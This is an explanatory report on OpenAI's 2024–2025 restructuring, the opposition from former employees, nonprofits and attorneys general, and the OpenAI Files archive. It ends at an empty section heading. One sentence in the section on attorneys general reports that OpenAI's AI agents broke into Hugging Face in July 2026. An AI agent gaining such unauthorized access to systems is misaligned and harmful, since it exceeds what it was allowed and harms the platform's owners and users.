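# The OpenAI Files and the 2025 campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

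## What did OpenAI want to change, and who had the power to stop it?

The OpenAI Files is an online archive of public evidence about OpenAI, the California company that makes ChatGPT. Two advocacy groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025, during a dispute over who should control and profit from OpenAI. OpenAI began as a charity, and that charity controls the business that grew out of it. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders set out to change the structure so that investors could earn unlimited returns. Former employees, nonprofits, academics and co-founder Elon Musk tried to stop them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were the officials best placed to do so. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and supervises charities on behalf of the public.

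### The charity of 2015 and the company of 2019

Sam Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in late 2015 as a nonprofit research lab incorporated in Delaware. Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company, and the founders did not want a business that answered to shareholders to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's legal purpose, usually called its mission, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

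By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit raised $137 million in cash donations. In 2019 its leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, mostly for computing power and staff, and they did not believe donors would ever give that much. So they created OpenAI LP, a subsidiary that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) described the safeguards when it announced the change. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

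Investors also accepted a profit cap, which in the first round was 100 times the sum invested. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit, whereas an investor with ordinary shares would keep all of it. TechCrunch used the $10 million example in 2019 and called it understandable that some people thought the company "limited" in name only. A cap that high has no effect unless OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history, but the founders had that outcome in mind.

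Later investors got less generous terms. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected the multiples to fall, and a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, records Altman putting the figure in "single digits" by 2021. With a cap of eight times, for example, the same $10 million could return at most $80 million. The limit was no longer remote for these investors, which probably helps explain why they wanted it removed.

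The nonprofit's control drew little attention until November 2023, when its board fired Altman as chief executive. Employees revolted, Microsoft (the largest backer) helped Altman, and he returned within days. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported that investors then began pressing OpenAI to give up its nonprofit status.

### The plan of December 2024

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI would move control of its core business out of the nonprofit. Under the plan OpenAI (2024) published on 27 December, the capped-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its economic interest for shares in the PBC, at a valuation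 set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own leadership and staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not specify what would happen to the profit caps, though Fortune (2024) said any limit on investors' returns was likely to change.

OpenAI's first argument for restructuring was that it needed to raise more money. Large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and investors willing to back OpenAI on that scale wanted conventional equity. OpenAI's lawyers gave figures in May 2025 in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which they sent to California's attorney general to answer the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. Google had committed $75 billion to AI, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year,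 and Musk's AI company, xAI, had raised more than $12 billion. These rivals were also competing for the same researchers, and OpenAI could not offer recruits a simple share in the business. According to the lawyers, many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. According to Obsolete, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion round unless it converted by the end of 2025, and investors in an earlier $6.6 billion round could reclaim their money with ten percent interest if it had not converted by October 2026.

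The lawyers then argued that if OpenAI fell behind for lack of capital, AGI would come from companies with no charitable purpose, and the nonprofit's control of OpenAI would do little good. The nonprofit had always found it hard to do more than control the company, but OpenAI expected a large holding of PBC shares to make it one of the best-resourced charities in history. Finally, OpenAI criticized the existing structure for not letting the board directly consider the interests of the people who financed the mission.

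The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported the first objections within a day of the December plan's announcement. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, worried that a rich but separate nonprofit would leave the PBC free to turn into a "normal company". The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), published in April by former employees, lawyers and researchers, made the fullest case against the plan. The signatories reminded the attorneys general that Altman had listed for Congress in May 2023 the features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission: control by the nonprofit, directors with a legal duty to the mission, a majority of independent directors, capped profits, and a rule that reserved AGI itself for the nonprofit to govern. The December plan would abolish some of these and leave the rest in doubt.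 The signatories also stressed that it would change who could go to court. An attorney general can enforce the duty that a charity's directors owe the public. The directors of a PBC owe the public no such duty, but their shareholders can sue them for neglecting profit.

The signatories also thought that no price would make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. They asked readers to imagine a charity devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. OpenAI had not offered a price for control, and the nonprofit would only exchange the economic interest it already held for shares. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Obsolete that the plan amounted to "a change of purpose", which OpenAI would have to ask a court to approve.

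The signatories' best argument was that investors had complained about an unfamiliar capital structure, and OpenAI had never explained why simplifying the shares required removing the nonprofit from control. OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge and change only the shares supports this. Altman called the compromise good enough that investors were "happy to continue to fund us", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported. The need for capital was therefore a serious argument against the caps but a poor one against nonprofit control. The signatories had a weaker answer to what OpenAI should do if it did run short of money. They accepted that its structure had competitive disadvantages, and suggested that it could lend its computing power and staff to another American developer if the aim was to beat China. That is consistent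 with the Charter, but it is a lot to ask of the leading company.

### What the attorneys general could do

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and its beneficiaries are often too many or too scattered to act. Delaware law makes the attorney general their representative. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

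OpenAI answered to two state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Rob Bonta of California had it because OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets in California, whose Supervision Act covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue about how far Bonta's powers reached, or which state's law applied, while the two sides were cooperating. A California lawsuit might well have begun with those questions. The California Department of Justice (2025) later wrote Bonta's authority into its agreement with OpenAI.

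Both offices began by investigating. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan, and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction. The review became public around the new year through a brief Delaware filed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). In California, a deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 to ask what its assets were worth and how it planned to transfer them. The letter, which CalMatters (2025) reported on, cited clauses in OpenAI's articles that make those assets "irrevocably dedicated" to charity.

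The attorneys general could also bargain, and their power to sue gave them leverage. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described "extensive negotiations" and the concessions they produced. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", a line that Not for Private Gain quoted in a later update. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who had signed the open letter, told Obsolete that only Musk's lawsuit or action by one of the attorneys general could enforce the mission.

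An attorney general could also do OpenAI great damage without suing, by taking a long time to decide. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI had to give California notice of a major transaction, and the attorney general then had no deadline for a decision. This account was more exact than Fortune's, which described Bonta's approval as a requirement. Billions of dollars depended on OpenAI meeting its own deadlines.

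*Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) argued that state attorneys general lack the resources to hold companies like OpenAI to account, and proposed a federal charter for the leading AI developers instead. Delaware has continued to use its powers, though. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the state had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

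### The announcement of 5 May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most contested part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control (OpenAI, 2025). The company would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder in it. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, said the directors made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice later put it more strongly, crediting "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides agree that the attorneys general influenced the decision, though each had a reason to say so. OpenAI still needed the two officials' goodwill, and Jennings could claim credit for the result.

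OpenAI planned to remove its profit caps. Altman wrote to employees that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense with many strong competitors, so OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* questioned this reasoning, because if competition had put enormous profits out of reach, the caps would never take effect and nobody would need to remove them. Investors who pushed for the change presumably thought their profits might reach the caps.

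The May plan would give the nonprofit less control than Taylor implied when he called it "extremely close" to the existing structure. Under the 2019 arrangement, the nonprofit's board governed the company directly, and its directors owed their duty to the mission. Under the new plan, the PBC would have its own board to manage the business. The nonprofit alone would appoint those directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. These powers are substantial, but the PBC's board would make most decisions.

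Suppose the PBC's directors had to decide whether to delay a lucrative model for another two months of safety tests. Delaware law tells them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit in its charter. They could release the model on time and still have done their duty. If the nonprofit's board disagreed, it could replace them, but it would first have to learn of the decision and find successors, and by then the model might be out. (The final terms of October 2025 changed the rule for safety decisions.)

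Taylor told reporters that, for the time being, the same people would sit on both boards. The nonprofit's directors would therefore know what the PBC's board was doing, but to dismiss the PBC's directors they would have to dismiss themselves. They would also owe different duties in each role, which can matter in a crisis. After the board voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, reportedly told Helen Toner, one of the directors, that she had violated her duties. Obsolete pointed out that Toner's duty was to humanity, not to shareholders. A PBC director would find it harder to make that defense, because she would also have to consider shareholders' interests.

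### Timeline

- Summer 2024: Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI
- 9 October 2024: start of Delaware's review
- 6 December 2024: California's letter to OpenAI
- 27 December 2024: OpenAI's restructuring plan
- 9 April 2025: petition to California's attorney general
- 11 April 2025: former employees' amicus brief (a filing by outsiders to help the court) in Musk's case
- April 2025: first Not For Private Gain letter
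- 5 May 2025: OpenAI's announcement that the nonprofit would keep control
- 12 May 2025: second Not For Private Gain letter
- 18 June 2025: publication of The OpenAI Files
- 27 October 2025: California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI
- 28 October 2025: Delaware's Statement of No Objection, and completion of the restructuring

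## Who opposed the plan before the archive appeared, and what did they achieve?

Three groups formally objected to OpenAI's plan between 9 and 17 April 2025. On 9 April, about sixty leaders of nonprofits, unions and foundations petitioned California's attorney general. On 11 April, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to consider their arguments in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain, an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, was dated 17 April. All three groups thought OpenAI was betraying its mission, but the petitioners wanted to move the nonprofit's assets away from OpenAI, while Not For Private Gain called for the nonprofit to keep control of the company.

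### The petition to California's attorney general

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) had made much of the petitioners' argument fifteen months earlier, in a letter to Bonta on 9 January 2024, soon after investors and staff forced Altman's return. Its president, Robert Weissman, suspected that the for-profit business now controlled the nonprofit, and asked Bonta to consider dissolving the nonprofit and giving its assets to other charities. California had done something similar with Blue Cross of California, which had to distribute more than $3.2 billion to health foundations when it moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary.

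Weissman wrote to Bonta three more times in 2024. After Reuters reported OpenAI's plan that September, he also wrote to both attorneys general, in Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*. He valued the nonprofit's claim at well over $30 billion but doubted that it could bargain for the money, because Altman sat on its board and would also run the company it had to bargain with. Before anyone had agreed on a price for the nonprofit's control, it had also apparently accepted investments that depended on its giving that control up.

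The coalition behind the April petition, which campaigns as EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to Bonta in late January 2025 (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action*, 2025). California had already been questioning OpenAI since 6 December 2024 (The Markup, 2025). In April the petitioners wrote that Bonta had opened his investigation in response to concerns "previously raised by ourselves and others". The dates suggest that concerns raised by others are more likely than the coalition's to have prompted the investigation, though news of the plan may have been enough by itself.

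The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the coalition, which also included several large foundations, the Teamsters and unions of food and domestic workers. Its petition was a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* relied on the law of charitable trusts, which requires a charity to use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, not for other good causes. The petitioners cited a 1977 case in which a California court refused to let a corporation that had run a hospital spend its assets on medical clinics. By 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had donations, software, research and a team of leading AI scientists, most of which it moved into its for-profit subsidiary that year. The petitioners considered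 this lawful only because the nonprofit's board kept control. They thought this control had failed in practice in November 2023 and that the December plan would end it formally as well. They also objected that in 2020, after Microsoft had begun investing, the nonprofit had removed from its stated purpose a commitment to seek to open-source its technology.

The petitioners also accused the nonprofit of breaking federal tax law, which bars tax-exempt organizations from letting their earnings enrich private parties. They cited reports that Microsoft would take 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment, and then 49 percent until it reached a cap of about $92 billion. The nonprofit would get only 2 percent during the second period.

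The organizations asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to conduct a forensic investigation, sue OpenAI and seek a court order halting the restructuring. They wanted the valuation of the nonprofit's assets to include its right to control OpenAI, and set a minimum of $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had offered for those assets in February. All of the assets would then go to charities fully independent of OpenAI. *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025), a press release from the Economic Security Project, one of the signatories, gives a larger figure of $300 billion, but that was the value of the whole company, including the investors' share.

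OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May, ten days after OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets. They said the nonprofit's main asset was now its stake in the for-profit business, received in 2019 as fair payment for what it transferred, based on an independent valuation. The lawyers rejected the comparison with health insurers and hospitals because the nonprofit was not converting, and because the earlier cases relied on a statute about health facilities. On tax, they pointed to Mozilla, whose charitable foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser and has commercial partners.

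The lawyers were less fair when they called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that this had been OpenAI's published plan when the petitioners wrote. Lovely also thought the lawyers' admission that investors had turned OpenAI down contradicted a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even after many investors refuse. The admission supported OpenAI's case for changing its shares, but it also strengthened the critics' suspicion that investors were behind the change.

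OpenAI's lawyers named Musk nearly twenty times. They accused the company's "most powerful detractors" of sponsoring a false story for commercial gain, and wrote that the petitioners' positions echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, complained to Lovely that OpenAI was implying the coalition worked with Musk. Meanwhile, OpenAI's representatives emailed coalition members offering a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". The petitioners had used Musk's bid as a minimum price, but OpenAI's lawyers offered no evidence that he had directed or paid for the petitioners' work.

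In April, Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit, Tong reported for Reuters in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The office did not see how the suit served the public interest, and thought Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes.

### The former employees and Musk's lawsuit

Musk claimed in federal court that OpenAI's leaders had obtained his donations by promising to keep the organization a nonprofit. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, because Musk had not shown he was likely to win. Fortune (2025) reported that she offered him an early trial instead.

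OpenAI and the other defendants had also asked her to dismiss the case. On 11 April the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig sought permission to file an amicus brief for twelve former OpenAI employees who supported Musk's side. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that most of them had worked on AI safety or policy. They recalled that OpenAI had presented the nonprofit's control as crucial to its strategy and a safeguard for its mission. Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure* reported that this control was a key reason many people had joined.

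Todor Markov, one of the twelve, wrote in an additional declaration that Altman had lied to employees about his part in making departing staff sign lifelong agreements not to criticize OpenAI. Markov concluded that the Charter was a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic people. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for caution. But he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he could have lost a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI responded that Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, was also a PBC, but this did not answer their complaint because Anthropic had never been a charity.

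The judge refused to accept the brief on 1 May. Gonzalez Rogers (2025) explained in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law offers a remedy for them, so more evidence about what OpenAI had told its staff could not change the answer. Eugene Volokh, who was local counsel on the brief, stressed on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that the judge had not yet decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. The former employees might have had a better chance earlier, when she was considering whether to block the restructuring and accepted briefs from Delaware's attorney general and from Encode, an advocacy group.

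In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of Musk's claims but let his fraud claims proceed, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI had argued that he filed them after a three-year deadline. In January 2026 she refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and sent the case to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

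Musk lost the case because he sued too late. An advisory jury reached that finding on 18 May 2026, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who was not bound by it, agreed. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI had completed the restructuring more than six months before the verdict.

Musk's lawsuit still helped OpenAI's other critics by making documents public. His complaint included a 2015 email in which Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The Not For Private Gain letter quoted the email, drew on a court filing in which OpenAI explained its investors' demands, and cited the former employees' request to be heard.

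### The Not For Private Gain letter

The Not For Private Gain letter became public around 23 April. It lists 37 signatories, 35 people and two organizations, though press counts differ. Ten of the people had worked at OpenAI, and Fortune noted that five of them had also joined the amicus brief. Lessig signed as well, as did three Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The organizations were the Center for Humane Technology and the Tech Oversight Project, which helped publish The OpenAI Files two months later.

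Not for Private Gain started from the wording of OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and pointed out that building AGI is only one way to do that. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Under the Charter, OpenAI would even stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first.

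A change can therefore make OpenAI more competitive without serving its mission. OpenAI would also have to show that humanity is better off if it beats its rivals, which the signatories doubted. They cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give its long-term safety team 20 percent of its computing power. They argued that OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first was what most distinguished it from its competitors, and that the plan would remove that duty.

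The signatories based their legal case on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision. Under that decision, the people who control a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. They exceed their powers if they do something that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose, even if directors with no personal interest approved the decision. Paying the nonprofit a fair price for its control would therefore not be enough to make the plan lawful.

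They listed six safeguards that protected the mission and compared them with the plan. The table also includes their May follow-up assessment of OpenAI's revised plan. "No by default" means the protection would disappear unless OpenAI specifically provided for it.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | Yes | No | No by default |
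| Leaders have a duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing and help a safer project | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the plan, preserve the safeguards and put thirteen questions to OpenAI, including what had changed since Altman praised its structure to Congress in 2023. They also wanted the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, and any director who had undermined the integrity of its decision to be removed. According to MarketBeat, OpenAI told reporters that the nonprofit would grow as the for-profit grew, which addressed money but not the signatories' main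 concern, control.

The petitioners in California had asked for almost the opposite remedy, so Bonta could not have given both groups everything they wanted. Both groups distrusted OpenAI's directors, but the petitioners wanted to take the nonprofit's wealth away from them, which would probably have left no charity in control of the company. Not For Private Gain proposed reforming the board and keeping it in charge of AGI.

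On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control the new company, which appeared to settle the dispute in Not for Private Gain's favor. A week later, a follow-up to Not for Private Gain, signed by five people, asked whether the company's directors would have to put the mission first, whether the nonprofit could make them do so, and whether the attorneys general could step in if it failed. It concluded that the revised plan would not guarantee any of these.

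The existing operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, but the PBC's directors would only have to balance the two. The nonprofit might be able to dismiss directors who favored profit, but their successors would have the same legal duty and might feel bound to make the same choice, even if they expected to be dismissed too.

Electing directors would also give the nonprofit less power than managing the company directly. The signatories quoted Delaware's supreme court, which has said that a majority of votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control".

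Reducing the nonprofit board's power over the company would also weaken the attorneys general, who supervise the board and can only make the company do what the board can make it do. Only large shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit, and the signatories knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced it.

The five signatories proposed that the new company's certificate of incorporation put the mission ahead of all other interests. They also proposed that the nonprofit keep at least its existing powers, or that OpenAI create another independent means of enforcement. They chose to focus on the duty to the mission rather than the profit caps, although they warned that removing the caps could transfer extraordinary wealth to investors. After OpenAI's lawyers confirmed the nonprofit's power to dismiss directors, Tyler Whitmer, one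 of the five, told Lovely that this was still "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had.

### What the pressure had achieved by 5 May

Like Taylor, OpenAI's lawyers cited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general when they explained the 5 May decision. The attorneys general had the power to make OpenAI listen, but it is unclear who the civic leaders were. On 15 April, six days after the petition, OpenAI had named its own commission to advise it on charitable work. Its members included Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, whose current head had signed the petition. The commission asked every petitioner for suggestions. The lawyers could have meant the petitioners, the commission or both.

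OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could have helped it fend off Musk's takeover bid, as Not for Private Gain noted. That was about two months before the April filings, so the campaign more likely made the original plan harder to defend than gave OpenAI the idea. By late April, the attorneys general had a detailed legal argument from prominent scholars, and Bonta had a formal petition to answer. The former employees' brief probably mattered least, since the judge had rejected it four days before the announcement, although it attracted press coverage.

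The opponents had won only part of what they wanted. The petitioners had not secured an independent valuation or an independent nonprofit. Not For Private Gain had won a promise that the nonprofit would keep control, but not the duties that would make that control effective. SoftBank, which led OpenAI's latest funding round, could take back part of its money if the restructuring failed, so it had good reason to object if it expected the nonprofit's control to reduce its returns. According to Lovely, its finance chief was untroubled by the new plan and said that "nothing has really changed".

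## What did The OpenAI Files add to the campaign?

By June 2025 OpenAI's opponents had taken their case to two attorneys general and a federal judge. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project wrote The OpenAI Files for the public and the press. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, spent about a year collecting material on OpenAI and a month turning it into a report, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The Midas Project monitors the leading AI companies. The Tech Oversight Project, which does similar work on the technology giants, had signed the Not For Private Gain letter in April.

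The OpenAI Files is an interactive website of more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words. It draws on more than 200 sources, according to The Tech Oversight Project's launch announcement, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). These include company disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and many news stories. Readers could have found nearly all of the material elsewhere, except for some confidential conversations with former employees and others close to OpenAI, which Field (2025) mentioned as a source in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

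The OpenAI Files groups its material into four areas: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, safety and transparency, and the directors' conflicts of interest. Earlier campaigners had written mostly about the restructuring and raised the other subjects to support their legal arguments.

### The findings on the restructuring

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) lists three findings on the restructuring. All three challenge OpenAI's announcement of 5 May, in which the company promised that the nonprofit would keep control.

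One addition concerned the profit cap. The publishers reminded readers that the cap was supposed to direct the proceeds to humanity if OpenAI built AI that could do all human labor. Johnston said in the announcement that each person might lose "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled". In May, Not For Private Gain had focused on the directors' duties instead, so the archive made the cap somewhat more prominent again.

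The publishers also accused OpenAI of presenting itself as the protector of nonprofit control while "potentially disempowering the nonprofit". They conceded that the nonprofit would keep control in a limited sense, but doubted that its board would have enough authority to hold the company to its mission. The archive added little to Not For Private Gain, which had made this argument five weeks earlier with more legal support.

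The last finding was that investors had pushed for the changes. This is hard to dispute, because OpenAI's lawyers had admitted in May that investors made their money conditional on reform. It is less clear whether the finding is damning, since OpenAI argued that it could not pursue the mission without the money.

The OpenAI Files set OpenAI's old statements beside new ones to show how far the company had moved. In March 2019 OpenAI said it had designed its new company to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it planned a company that would "balance shareholder interests" with other interests. By the time the Files appeared, OpenAI had dropped part of the December plan but still intended to balance those interests, so the comparison was still fair.

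Readers could follow The OpenAI Files without knowing charity law. The earlier groups had addressed officials and a judge, who needed legal arguments, and the judge had declined to accept the former employees' brief partly because it contained factual assertions. The archive consists largely of such assertions, which could help a journalist or voter decide whether to believe OpenAI's assurances.

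The earlier groups wanted the attorneys general to sue OpenAI or stop the plan. The OpenAI Files proposed reforms mainly for OpenAI itself to adopt: keep the profit caps, give the mission priority, accept strong oversight of its past commitments, and vet its leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, one of the archive's publishers, also urged lawmakers and regulators in general terms to treat OpenAI as warily as other big technology companies.

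Johnston wrote that the nonprofit's structure created "a legal obligation to every reader of this report", though readers would have to rely on an attorney general to enforce it.

### The evidence about Altman and the directors

The May plan relied heavily on the directors' judgment. Nearly the same people would weigh the mission against profit on the company's board and then decide, on the nonprofit's board, whether they had weighed it properly. The more a structure depends on judgment, the more it matters who the directors are and what they stand to gain, so the archive's material on personalities was relevant to a dispute about corporate law.

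Some of the archive's material is only opinion. The archive quotes Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who told colleagues in 2023 that she did not "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, who did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button". Both remarks came from an article Karen Hao had published in The Atlantic a month before the archive's release.

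The allegation that Altman misled the board is more serious. In one of the archive's examples, he told directors that OpenAI's legal team had approved an exemption from a safety process when it had not. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors is of little use if its board does not know what the company is doing, and the board relies on the chief executive for much of that information. The agreements that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign raise the same problem. Vox reported in 2024, in a passage the archive reproduces, that anyone who refused to sign or later criticized the company could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars. Former employees who knew about a safety problem therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet.

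The OpenAI Files criticized OpenAI for treating directors as independent if they owned no OpenAI equity, even if they had stakes in companies that did business with it. It also gave what The Verge called the publishers' "best guess" at Altman's own investments, which included the energy company Helion, Retro Biosciences, Reddit and Stripe, all of which had some overlapping business with OpenAI.

Not For Private Gain (2026) later listed similar ties among the other directors. Bret Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. Such ties could sway a director who owns no OpenAI shares. If the board had to decide whether to hold back a new model for safety reasons, for example, Taylor's and D'Angelo's companies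 would probably like to have the model sooner, and Ogunlesi's fund does better when AI companies need more computing power.

The case is weaker for the profit caps. A customer gains nothing directly when OpenAI's investors earn more, and might prefer lower prices. The publishers complained that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the restructuring decision, but most of these ties gave directors a reason to favor OpenAI's growth in general rather than unlimited returns for investors. A conflict of interest also doesn't show that a director acted on it.

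Other campaigners made more documented use of this part of the archive than of any other. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) questioned whether some directors whom OpenAI called independent really were, and cited the archive's page on board conflicts in a footnote. In September 2026 the group said that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and again referred readers to the archive for documentation. These documents came from people who were already allies, and the first appeared after OpenAI had completed the restructuring.

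In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating whether charitable money invested in startups had raised the value of companies in which executives or directors held stakes. The investigation overlaps with the archive's concerns, but the committee could easily have learned of the issue from news coverage.

### Limits and reception

Johnston described the work to The Verge as "an archival project" that let readers draw their own conclusions, but the announcement called OpenAI "an unaccountable Big Tech giant" that was putting lives at risk. Advocates chose the evidence, and a reader who saw only the archive would get a poor idea of OpenAI's side. The number of documents, two hundred, can also mislead, because some of the most damaging passages go back to a few people who fell out with Altman around November 2023. Some critics had also gone to a competitor.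 Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", left for Anthropic.

The publishers could not compel documents, so they had to guess at Altman's portfolio and parts of OpenAI's corporate structure. Delaware's attorney general had by then been reviewing the restructuring for eight months and could ask OpenAI for the original documents. For an investigator with that access, the archive was probably more useful as a list of things to check than as proof.

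The publishers said they had received no funding, editorial direction or other help from Musk, his company xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor. They had good reason to say so, since OpenAI's lawyers had spent much of their May letter to California linking the company's critics to Musk.

OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune when they first covered the archive. Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) noted that news outlets had already reported much of the information. Nolan wrote mostly about Altman and the colleagues who had lost confidence in him, and covered the restructuring in a few paragraphs. TechCrunch also covered the archive, and NASCUS, an association of state credit union regulators, reposted its article as *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*.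 So the archive brought old evidence back into the news when the 5 May announcement might have ended the story, though more as a story about Altman than about who should control OpenAI.

### The open letter of August 2025

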